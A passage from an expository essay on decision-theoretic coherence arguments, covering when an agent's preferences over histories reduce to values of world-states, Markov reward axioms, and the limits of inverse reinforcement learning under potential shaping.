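A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. The player scores points only for the last number and knows how many points each number is worth.

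An efficient program would store the best score obtainable from each number at each turn. From 23, the four options lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The value stored for 23 at turn 5 must therefore be the highest value stored for those four numbers at turn 6. If the four values are 40, 55, 38 and 90, the entry for 23 must be 90. If it is 95, at least one of the five entries is wrong.

We can find that error without knowing the scoring rule. The rule determines the values at the end of the game, but how the values on one turn relate to those on the next depends only on which moves are possible. Wentworth emphasises this because it suggests a way to examine a system whose goals we don't know. In *Q-learning*, for instance, a system learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation, then picks the action with the highest learned value. We could check whether those values satisfy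 the Bellman equation, the relationship between present and future values mentioned earlier. When rewards come only at the end, this equation is the backward rule that Wentworth and Lorell use.

Wentworth thinks people's learned values often fail such a check. Someone who hears that spreading a certain message is very important may come to value spreading it, even if this doesn't help with anything else they want, and the message then gets copied much like a virus.

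Wentworth concludes that if a system's values fail the check, it doesn't maximise any utility function over final states. That is a little too strong. Suppose the two final states have v(A) = 1 and v(B) = 0, but a faulty cache lists their values one step earlier as 10 and 5, when both should be 1. The agent still goes to A whenever it consults the cache, so it gets the best result. A wrong value matters only if it changes a choice, so it is safer to test the policy directly.

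*Coherence of Caches and Agents* goes on to do this with a cycle of snacks. An agent that has a cookie always exchanges it for a carrot, one that has a carrot exchanges it for a pizza, and one that has a pizza exchanges it for a cookie. In each case it could have kept what it had. Wentworth considers two ways of treating ties. If an agent that is indifferent must choose at random, then these reliable choices can't be ties, and we get

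v(cookie) > v(pizza) > v(carrot) > v(cookie),

which is impossible. If an indifferent agent may do as it likes, each ">" becomes "≥", and the three snacks have to be worth the same. The toy theorem treats ties in this second way.

The second treatment leaves room for other goals. Suppose the agent could also throw its snack away and end up with an empty plate, but never does. Then we can give each snack a value of 1 and the empty plate a value of 0. The agent keeps cycling through the snacks, but it always makes sure it has something to eat. If it also refuses a free cookie whenever its plate is empty, then the empty plate must be worth at least as much as the cookie, and all four outcomes have equal value. So a single cycle isn't enough to show that an agent has no goal, unless the conflicting choices link all the outcomes.

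A reader asked Wentworth what makes the distant future different from the near future here. He answered with some algebra, which shows that rewards along the way can produce any table of values at all. For a move from s at time t to s′ at time t + 1, set

reward = V(s, t) − V(s′, t + 1).

(The formula in his comment has the sign reversed.) If the table lists 7 for the present state, and 1 and 0 for the two states within reach, the rewards for those moves are 6 and 7, respectively. For each move, the reward plus the value of the next state is then 7, which matches the value of the present state. Any table of values passes the check if we can choose the rewards afterwards.

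### "Some specific stuff"

This is the basis of Wentworth's reply to the objection that everything maximises some utility function. Wentworth and Lorell say that the objection usually reflects ignorance of what coherence is about. They say the question was always whether a system maximises a utility function over "some specific stuff", which in their theorem is the final state, rather than over anything at all. A footnote exempts Shah because, they report, he said he knew that the objection was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different point.

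They compare coherence to an electric field. We can produce almost any field by arranging charges, so a field on its own can't look wrong. But in a region without charges, the field entering any closed surface must equal the field leaving it, and we can check this without knowing where the charges are. Charges stand for the things an agent cares about directly, and the region without charges stands for the time before the agent reaches them. When asked about value in intermediate states, Wentworth said the theorem would extend to occasional rewards, as long as there was plenty of "empty space" between them.

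This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no content. But it requires us to specify first what an agent's utility is about, so we can't learn that from coherence alone. The theorem tests whether any unequal values of final states could explain a particular policy. Even if the policy passes, the agent might have other reasons for what it does. The result for one policy also isn't evidence about how many capable agents would pass.

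According to the critic in the comments, people answer the objection that everything maximises something by restricting the utility functions to ones over things that humans recognise as important. The critic said the remaining maximisers may well be frightening, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be one of them.

Wentworth gave two answers. The older one is that designers will train AI systems to use resources efficiently, because people care about resources and can easily measure their use. He still thinks this is right, but now prefers an argument about distance. Most utility functions that fit a system's behaviour are about things close to the system in time and space. If a system makes and carries out long-term plans that strongly affect distant parts of the world, he said, it must at least approximately maximise a utility function over those parts.

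The older answer is a claim about what people will build, so it's the sort of premise Shah asked for. The critic accepted that training would give a system preferences about resources that look sensible to us, but thought it was a big step to a system that maximises them. A system could rank many outcomes in ways we like and have no preference between others. The newer answer is closer to the theorem, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The proof starts with a policy that is optimal for the final state and shows what its choices must be like. Wentworth needs something closer to the reverse, that any system with large and deliberate effects on the distant future chooses as though only the distant future mattered. An agent could have such effects while also caring about how it brings them about.

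### When paths never meet

The critic also argued that any system counts as optimising something far away under a suitable description of its effects. Wentworth disagreed, because his theorem needs only a notion of space and time. He is right once the modeller has fixed the states, because relabelling A and B cannot make the policy of staying put optimal when their final values differ. But the critic has a point about the earlier stage, when the modeller decides how much detail a state contains.

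Another commenter showed this with a building whose front door and side door both lead to prize rooms A and B. If only the final room has value, a policy of going to room A from the front door and room B from the side door is optimal only when the rooms are equally valuable. Suppose instead that room A is worth 1, room B is worth 0, and the agent gets a bonus of 3 for walking straight ahead, which leads to room A from the front and room B from the side. The policy is then optimal, because room A is worth 4 and room B is worth 0 from the front, while room B is worth 3 and room A is worth 1 from the side. We can write the bonus into the final states by recording which door the agent used. "Room A from the front door" and "room A from the side door" are then different states, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and the conflict disappears.

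In the extreme case, every state contains a full record of how the agent got there, so the possible paths branch and never rejoin. Byrnes pointed out that if the agent also starts from the same place every time, the theorem rules out nothing. Whatever path the agent takes, we can give its endpoint a value of 1 and every other endpoint a value of 0. Moves off that path can't conflict with these values, because they lead only to endpoints worth 0.

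At the finest level of detail, the state of the real world may preserve its whole history. Under the usual laws of physics, the exact state at one time determines the exact state at any other, so no difference between two routes ever completely vanishes. Byrnes gives the example of someone who prefers never to use their little finger, which in principle is equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. He regards this as an irrelevant technicality, since different routes often do lead to the same state as far as anyone can measure. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050 can do whatever they like for 25 years and then alter the ledger. If the ledger can't be altered, he thinks we should describe it as a way of building an agent that cares about history. That usage seems right, but it means the theorem rules something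 out only when states are coarse enough to omit some of the past and the agent doesn't care about what they omit.

### Uncertainty, memory and small mistakes

A Markov decision process also assumes that the agent can see the whole state. Wentworth and Lorell think it would be easy to add some randomness to what happens after each action, but that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the present state. Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, each cured by a different pill. She thinks the first illness is 90% likely, so she takes the first pill, which cures her if she has the first illness and leaves her ill if she has the second. The theorem describes her policy by the actual state. In one state she ends up well when she could have ended up ill, and in the other she ends up ill when she could have ended up well. Those choices are consistent only if she values being well and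 being ill equally. In fact she does care about her health, but she can choose only on the basis of what she knows.

The agent also has no memory besides the state itself. This excludes Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent with that policy might trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, but not if it had already turned down the egg. The theorem can't represent this unless the state records past offers, and then paths that would otherwise lead to the same state may lead to different ones. So the theorem doesn't settle the dispute about whether agents need complete preferences.

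Agents that do well under uncertainty will probably have such a memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with strong average performance must have a model of the world and a memory that works somewhat like beliefs. Earlier results had shown only that these structures are one way to achieve optimal behaviour. Nayebi's theorems are about what a capable agent has to keep track of, not what it values, but they suggest that Wentworth and Lorell's result covers a kind of agent unlike the capable agents that people worry about.

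The theorem is more robust to mistakes, which real agents also make. If a policy always gets within a small amount ε of the best final value it could reach, and it makes two conflicting choices between A and B, then v(A) and v(B) differ by at most ε. They would be equal if the policy were perfectly optimal. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that it's wrong to dismiss coherence theorems on the grounds that nobody is perfectly optimal.

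However, the margin grows with the length of the loop. In the snack cycle, two values can differ by as much as 2ε. A larger ring could have 101 states, with values that fall from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01. Suppose that with one step left, the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, and it always moves. It never loses more than 0.01, but its choices form a loop through every state, so two values in the loop can differ by as much as 1. If the same agent started in the best state with a hundred steps to go, it would end up in the worst. Being nearly optimal at each step is therefore much weaker than being nearly optimal over the whole process, and only the second limits how much an agent with a long planning horizon can lose.

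### Bob's debt

Wentworth ends *Coherence of Caches and Agents* by saying that coherence is interesting for long-term planning, whereas even a rock's behaviour is consistent with maximising short-term utility. Byrnes replied in the comments that this seems to allow only two possibilities, a system that coherently pursues a long-term goal or an uninteresting object like a rock. His counterexample is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity all the time.

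Suppose Bob can end up in one of two final states, debt-free or still owing $2,000. In one situation, he can earn the money honestly or do nothing, and he earns it. In another, there is no work, but he could cheat a friend out of $2,000, and he refuses. The first choice requires v(debt-free) ≥ v(owing), and the second requires v(owing) ≥ v(debt-free). Both hold only if the values are equal, so by the theorem's test Bob is like the agent that always stays put. But if being debt-free is worth 1 and we subtract 5 for cheating, both choices make sense. Cheating is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and refusing is worth 0.

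Wentworth and Lorell say that if a system fails their test and we can still model it well as a utility maximiser, short-range objectives must dominate its efforts. Bob's honour overrides his long-term goal of being free of debt when the two conflict. But in every other situation he may plan years ahead, and knowing that goal would help a creditor predict his behaviour. Bob still fails the test because he cares about the means in one kind of situation, however much evidence the rest of his behaviour gives of his long-term goal.

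We could make Bob pass by adding "has cheated a friend" to the description of the final state. As with the traveller's diary, this describes him accurately only if he cares about the record rather than the act.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues that caring about future states is not all-or-nothing. People care about other things as well as the future, and they still invented rocket engines. He nevertheless thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and he grants that a system with no other preferences would be more effective at bringing that future about. Designers who want capable systems therefore have a reason to avoid adding other concerns, but the strength of that reason depends on how much those concerns get in the way. Bob, for example, loses $2,000 only in the rare case where cheating is the only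 way to pay his debt.

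## Assumptions that turn preferences over histories into values of states

The final-state theorem assumes that only the end of a history has value. We can examine the second claim without that assumption. Suppose an agent satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms over histories. We need a further condition before we can describe its utility as a sum of the values of states, and we can show this with histories of only two steps.

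### Four short histories

Suppose an agent spends each of two days in place A or place B, and likes variety. The histories AB and BA are worth 1 to it, and AA and BB are worth 0. It ranks lotteries over these four histories by expected utility, so it satisfies every axiom. Now try to find a value f for the first day's place and a value g for the second day's place that add up to the right totals:

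f(A) + g(B) = 1 and f(B) + g(A) = 1

f(A) + g(A) = 0 and f(B) + g(B) = 0.

Adding the two equations in the first line gives f(A) + f(B) + g(A) + g(B) = 2. Adding the two in the second line gives 0 for the same sum, so no values of f and g satisfy all four equations.

Discounting the second day doesn't help, because f and g were already allowed to differ in any way. Changing the numbers while keeping the ranking doesn't help either, because ranking AB above AA still requires g(B) > g(A), and ranking BA above BB still requires g(A) > g(B), which can't both be true.

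A coin toss between AB and BA gives the agent an even chance of being in each place on each day, and so does a coin toss between AA and BB. An agent that adds up values for days must therefore be indifferent between the two tosses. The agent in this example prefers the first, because its utility depends on how the days combine. It always gets a utility of 1 from the first toss and 0 from the second.

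### Separability and stationarity

Economists met this problem when they studied consumption over time. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for adding up discounted utilities over time, according to Pitis (2019), *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*.

*Separability* requires that what happens at some times makes no difference to the agent's preferences about other times. Given some technical conditions, we can then write utility as a sum with one term for each time. Separability rules out the agent that likes variety and anyone who enjoys a rest more after hard work.

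*Stationarity* requires that if two histories begin the same way, removing the shared beginning and moving the rest earlier doesn't change which is better. For example, an agent might want to be in A on the first day and B on the second, and get one point for each. Its utility is a sum, so it satisfies separability. But after a first day in A it prefers B to A, and if that day is removed, it prefers A to B. Stationarity therefore rules out caring about dates for their own sake.

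With both conditions, the utility of a history x₁, x₂, x₃, … takes the familiar form

v(x₁) + γv(x₂) + γ²v(x₃) + …,

where γ is a fixed discount factor. The conditions are very restrictive. There are 1,024 ways to spend ten days in two places, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms let each have its own utility. Under separability, 20 numbers are enough, two for each day. Under both conditions we need only v(A), v(B) and γ.

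These results don't transfer directly to an agent that acts in the world. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that the older theorems allow any item in a sequence to follow any other, but an agent can move from a given state only to some others. Pitis adds that most of the older work assumed that outcomes were certain. Researchers in reinforcement learning therefore looked for new axioms.

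### A theorem about reward

Their interest came from the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal called *reward*. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the agent's latest step.

Without that restriction, the hypothesis adds nothing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues observe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that we can reward each step by the amount it changes the utility of the history so far. If a single day has utility 0 for the agent that likes variety, then a second day spent in B gets a reward of 1 if the first was spent in A, and 0 if it was spent in B. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but whoever assigns them has to remember everything that has happened.

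Bowling and colleagues show exactly what a Markov reward requires. Let a *transition* t be one step, consisting of an observation and an action. Write t·h for the history that starts with t and continues with h, and write ε for the empty history. If L is a lottery over histories, then t·L is the same lottery with t put in front of every history. Finally, give each transition a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. Their new axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires the agent to be indifferent between

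[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·L) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] M

and

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·M) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] L

for all lotteries L and M and every transition t. In other words, putting t first multiplies the difference in value between L and M by γ(t). The easiest case is γ(t) = 1. Suppose a coin toss will give you one of two holidays, and you must decide now which of them would start with an hour's wait at the airport. You have to be indifferent, even if one holiday is much better than the other.

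The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility function u, whose expected value represents those preferences, and a reward r(t) for each transition such that

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The rewards are unique up to the choice of unit. For a history of three transitions, the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

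The proof is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function, and we can choose its zero point so that u(ε) = 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the new axiom with L = h and M = ε. The two lotteries must have the same expected utility, so after multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) we get

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the formula we wanted. Conversely, the formula implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every history h. Equating the left side for two histories and rearranging gives the axiom.

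We can use the theorem to check the agent that likes variety, treating a day in A or B as a transition. The formula requires

u(AB) − u(AA) = γ(A)[u(B) − u(A)] = 1

u(BB) − u(BA) = γ(B)[u(B) − u(A)] = −1.

The first line requires u(B) > u(A), and the second requires u(A) > u(B). So the agent breaks the new axiom, however it ranks histories that last a single day.

An agent that satisfies all five axioms doesn't necessarily have values for states, because its reward can depend on its actions. For example, a robot that gets a reward of 1 for every twitch satisfies the axioms. So does a version of Shah's construction, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state is optimal for some Markov reward, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note. The new axiom limits how an agent's preferences can vary with its past, but deriving values of states also requires assuming that the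 reward depends only on the state the agent reaches.

### From memoryless agents to indifferent ones

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh put several such axioms in order of strength. In the table, each axiom is an addition to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

| Added axiom | Utility of a history | A preference it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | None |
| Memorylessness | Reward for the first transition, plus a multiplier times the utility of the rest | Wanting B after A and A after B |
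| Additivity | Sum of the rewards | Letting one part of a trip change how much the rest matters |
| Path-obliviousness | Value of the last state minus value of the first | Liking one route more than another |

*Memorylessness* means that the agent's past makes no difference when it compares two possible futures from its present state. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if we allow γ(t) to be greater than 1 and exclude transitions after which nothing matters. Additivity is equivalent to the case in which γ(t) is always 1.

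Preferences can be memoryless without being additive. Suppose a traveller values the coast road at 1, the motorway at 0 and a good dinner at 4, but the coast road is so tiring that everything after it counts for half. The traveller prefers the coast road if nothing follows, but prefers the motorway if dinner follows, because the coast road and dinner are worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, while the motorway and dinner are worth 4. Dinner is welcome after either road, so these preferences can be memoryless. They are not additive, because additivity implies that if one road is better than another, it is still better when the same dinner follows both.

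*Path-obliviousness* is the stronger assumption that any two routes between the same two states are equally good. We can then pick a state from which the agent can reach all the others, and let φ(s) be the utility of any route from that state to s. Since utilities add up, a history that goes from s to s′ must be worth φ(s′) − φ(s). If every history under comparison begins in the same state, this gives the second claim, that utility depends only on world-states and not on the route to them.

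A set of axioms therefore implies the second claim, but one of them, path-obliviousness, is close to the claim itself. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say path-obliviousness suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics, figure skating or diving, where judges score the performance. They don't present it as a requirement of rationality.

Pitis derives a similar formula from preferences over a starting state together with the policy the agent will follow from there. He objects to ranking bare histories because a history can leave out the risks the agent took. If a driver speeds home and nothing goes wrong, it isn't clear whether we should judge the drive by what happened or by what could have happened. The most important of his seven axioms, *dynamic consistency*, requires the agent to rank plans the same way before and after it takes the action that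 leads to them. He also assumes that earlier history doesn't affect preferences.

Pitis's result, like memorylessness, gives each step a reward and a multiplier, and some multipliers can be greater than 1. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but never climb up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also gives utilities to walks that include jumps. These preferences don't look irrational. But if the only states are the three paths, no rewards with a fixed discount factor fit all these utilities, and rewards chosen to fit the best walks put two of the paths in the wrong order. So even the standard form of reward in reinforcement learning is more restrictive than Pitis's axioms require.

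### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who wants a Markov reward that makes an agent do a given task. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each kind, the paper gives an environment and a task for which no Markov reward works.

One of their tasks is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, when the state is just the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others. The reason is easier to see in a smaller example. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a green button in each. Its task is to use a different button in each room, so red–green and green–red are acceptable. Let V be the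 total discounted reward from a policy. Then

V(red–green) + V(green–red) = V(red–red) + V(green–green),

because each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights. If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, the left side would be larger. The arithmetic is the same as for AB and BA.

By contrast, suppose that every policy is acceptable except green–green. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for green ranks all three acceptable policies above green–green. But if the designer also wants those three to be equally good, the equation implies that green–green is equally good too.

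Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues is less convincing. Its acceptable policy differs from a bad one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce the same histories, so an agent with preferences over histories has no reason to distinguish them. This reply doesn't apply to the task with two buttons, which does produce different histories and violates temporal γ-indifference.

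Such tasks aren't rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

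The original theorem says only that some environments have such tasks. A recent review, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), restates the result as though every finite environment had one, which is too strong. If there is only one state, a policy is just a choice of action, and we can give a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the rest.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) instead drops continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom with the weakest money-pump argument behind it. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority. For example, a robot might choose whichever route is less likely to end in disaster, however small the difference, and consider how much it will earn only when the risks are equal. No single number can represent these preferences. The theorem still assumes memorylessness, so it excludes the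 agent that likes variety.

### A book and a song

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo gives more natural examples of goals about history. In one, an author wants to write a book that will have at least one reader in each of the next thousand years. In any given year, the records of whether somebody read it in earlier years may be missing or false. So there may be no snapshot of the world that shows whether the author has succeeded.

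A two-year version shows that this goal can't be represented as a sum of values for separate years. If the history "read, read" is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0, then "read, read" and "unread, unread" together are worth 1, while the two mixed histories together are worth 0. Separability requires these totals to be equal.

Still, the book is less of a problem for Bowling and colleagues' theorem than it looks. Let an unbroken run be worth 0 and a broken one −1. A year with a reader gets a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and a year without one gets a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0. After the first missed year, later events don't affect the total, which matches the preferences of an author who cares only about keeping the run unbroken.

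The problem returns if the author also cares about anything else, such as money. Suppose it is year 500, nobody has opened the book yet that year, and the author's estate could pay someone $10 to read it. The estate would pay if the book had been read every year until then, but would rather keep the money if somebody had missed a year in the third century. The present state could be the same in both cases, so memorylessness rules out this sensible pair of choices.

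Ngo's other example, which he got from Shah, is a musician who wants to play a whole great song. The musician wouldn't be satisfied with playing the final note while falsely believing that the rest had come before it. Ngo thinks people who judge actions by moral rules or by character also care about histories, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. He also gives a technical example, Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI out of services that each have limited time and resources. Whether a service has stayed within its budget depends on everything it has used so far.

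### Adding memory to the state

The usual remedy is to put whatever matters about the past into the state. For the agent that likes variety, we replace the state "in B" with two states, "in B after A" and "in B after B", and give a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. For the robot on the grid, the state must include its first direction, and for the author's estate, it must include whether anyone has missed a year.

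Reinforcement learning has a standard tool for this, the *reward machine*. It is a small program that moves between a finite number of internal states as certain events happen, and its reward depends on the internal state. *FORM* (2025) describes that state as an external memory. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent has to collect ore and then take it to a marketplace. Arriving there earns 1 if the agent collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum, so the machine's state has to record which one. Abel and Ho mention similar work on agents that want a running total to end up within a certain range, where the state has to include the total so far.

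Pitis gives a general method for redefining states so that, given the current state, the past makes no difference to the agent's preferences. The method groups two histories together if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all future policies in the same way after both. Each group becomes a new state. But he warns that there may be uncountably many groups, even if the original set of states was finite.

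This remedy keeps the mathematics intact by changing what counts as a state. "In B after A" includes part of the route, so it isn't a state of the world. An agent that values being in B after A cares about a short summary of its history. As with the traveller's diary, the second claim rules something out only if we limit how much the summary can record. For example, an agent that remembers only where it was the previous day can want to be somewhere different today, but it can't want to spend its tenth day where it spent its first.

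Including memories in the snapshot, which is possible because they are physical, doesn't rescue the second claim. If the state contains the musician's memory, then a false memory of playing the first 99 notes is as good as having played them, which the musician denies. If the state instead contains the fact that the musician played them, it distinguishes the two cases but is no longer a snapshot. The musician's goal is therefore incompatible with the second claim. Ngo adds that if we use reversible physics to recover the past from the exact present, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over histories.

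### Whether breaking these axioms costs the agent anything

Coherence arguments don't support the second claim, because an agent can break the extra axioms without following a dominated strategy. The agent that likes variety is an example. It will pay a penny to spend its second day in B if it spent the first in A, and a penny to spend it in A if it spent the first in B. If we consider only places, it pays both to swap A for B and to swap B for A, but each time it gets a history that it prefers even after paying the penny. It maximises expected utility over histories, so no available plan is better by its own standards.

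The agent also has no reason to abandon its plans halfway through, because its preferences satisfy independence. Suppose a plan leads to the beginning h with some positive probability q, and the agent is deciding whether to follow h with L or with M. It is choosing between q(h·L) + (1 − q)D and q(h·M) + (1 − q)D, where the lottery D represents the plan's other branches, which are the same either way. By independence, the agent ranks these in the same order as h·L and h·M, so once h has happened, it will still want to do what it planned. Bowling and colleagues call this *sequential consistency*, and the argument for it doesn't use temporal γ-indifference.

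Breaking independence can cost an agent money. Suppose a van driver must keep expected fuel use to at most 5 litres and, within that limit, earn as much as possible. There is an even chance that the road will be closed, in which case the van stays put. If the road is open, the driver can take a fast route that uses 10 litres and earns $10, or a slow one that uses 4 litres and earns $5. Before the driver knows whether the road is open, the fast route has an expected fuel use of 5 litres, so it is allowed. Once the driver learns that the road is open, the expected use rises to 10 litres. A driver who applies the rule again at that point has to switch to the slow route and earns $5 less. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints of this kind break both independence and sequential consistency.

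Stationarity is a closer case. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but when the hundredth day comes, they would rather have the $100. Someone could charge them $1 to switch to the later payment and another $1 to switch back, leaving them with $98 on a day when they could have had $100. They lose money because they change their minds. A person who kept to the original ranking would wait for the $110 and never pay the second dollar. That person might still violate stationarity by preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but they wouldn't lose anything by it.

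An agent can also lose by forgetting. Suppose a coin toss decides where an agent that likes variety spends its first day. If it can't remember the result, it has only an even chance of picking the other place on the second day, so its expected utility is 0.5 instead of the 1 it would get if it remembered. A better memory would help the agent by its own standards, while a preference for A or for B wouldn't.

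Researchers mostly justify the extra axioms on grounds other than avoiding loss. Pitis argues that without strong assumptions about preferences, we could infer little about an agent's future behaviour from its past, and learning would be impossible. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards based on whole histories are hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. These are good reasons for a designer to choose a simple reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything the agent needs to compare futures. That doesn't follow, because the position of a musician's hands may be enough to predict the final note but not to tell whether that note will complete the song.

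## Whether behaviour reveals which states an agent values

Suppose the second claim is true of some agent, so that it cares about world-states and not about how they come about. We might hope to find out which states it values by watching it for long enough.

Machine learning researchers call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses the usual task of finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible under a given reward function. It starts with a policy, or a record of someone's behaviour, and looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions will usually fit. A function that gives every state the same reward always fits because, as in the trivial case of the toy theorem, it makes every policy optimal. No record of optimal behaviour can therefore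 rule out an agent that doesn't care which state it ends up in.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They offered this as a heuristic, and it's a sensible one, but an agent's real preferences needn't be the ones that maximise that margin.

### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

Ruling out constant rewards isn't enough. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and let γ be the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that we can add

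γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a history s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting as we go:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts.

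This technique, *potential shaping*, was meant for training. A designer who wants a robot to reach a distant goal might reward it for getting closer. If there is no matching penalty for moving away, the robot can circle and collect the bonus on each lap. Bonuses that come from a potential cancel out over each lap, so circling gains nothing.

For anyone trying to infer values, the same fact is bad news. Take a pensioner who spends every other day at home, and goes to either the beach or the museum on the days in between. Her reward each day depends only on where she is, and each day counts for half as much as the one before, so γ = 0.5. Here are her rewards before and after shaping:

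| Place | Potential Φ | Reward before | Added | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Beach | 4 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −1 |
| Museum | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3 |

Shaping changes home from the worst place to be to the best. But if she starts at home, her discounted total is the same before and after shaping: 2 if she always picks the beach, and 2/3 if she always picks the museum. The same is true of every history that starts at home, because the extra rewards add up to −Φ(home) = 0. So we could know exactly how much she values each of these histories and still not know whether she likes a day at the beach more than a day at home.

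If she is also allowed to stay at home two days running, the two sets of rewards lead to different behaviour. With the original rewards, she earns nothing by staying in, so she keeps going to the beach. With the shaped rewards, staying in forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, twice as much as going out, so she never leaves.

That option also shows how the second claim can help. If she can reach all three places from home, the extra reward for a day at home depends on where she goes next, unless all three places have the same potential. If they do, shaping adds the same constant to every state and the ranking doesn't change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, covers the general case. If rewards can depend on actions, no amount of behavioural data removes the ambiguity that shaping creates. If they depend only on states, the data can determine them up to a constant,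 but only when the moves available to the agent satisfy a further condition.

### What different kinds of evidence leave open

Besides shaping, the size of a reward can also be ambiguous. If the pensioner always chooses optimally, she makes the same trips whether the beach is worth 3 or 300. We learn more from an agent that makes mistakes in a regular way. The usual assumption is that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. When the pensioner is at home, going to the beach next and then acting optimally is worth 2, while going to the museum next is worth 1. If she is noisily rational, she goes to the beach with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73% of the time. If we saw her go 95% of the time, the difference in value would have to be about 2.9.

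A constant reward predicts that she'd choose each place half the time, so her choices now rule it out. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that rewards can never be identified. But both reward functions in the table predict 73%, so noise doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the problem in terms of the long-run values of states. If a policy gives every action some probability, then for any choice of these values, exactly one reward function gives the states those values and makes the policy optimal in a version of the problem that rewards some randomness.

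Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of evidence leave open when there is an unlimited amount of it. These are some of their results:

| What we know | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
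| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| All preferences between lotteries over complete histories | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, the unit of measurement, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| How often a noisy judge prefers each part of a history to each other part | Rewards for impossible moves |

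To illustrate the entry about dividing reward, suppose the only way to reach either place is a bus that goes to the beach or the museum with equal probability. Rewards of 3 and 1 average 2, and so do rewards of 2 and 2, so we cannot tell from any of the pensioner's choices which pair is right.

In the earlier example, choices among lotteries gave us a utility for each city. Here the lotteries are over complete histories, so we can learn from the choices how much better one history is than another, but not which days make it better. We can work that out from the comparisons in the last row, because they include very short pieces of a history, such as a single day at home compared with no day at all. This also requires the judge's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the options.

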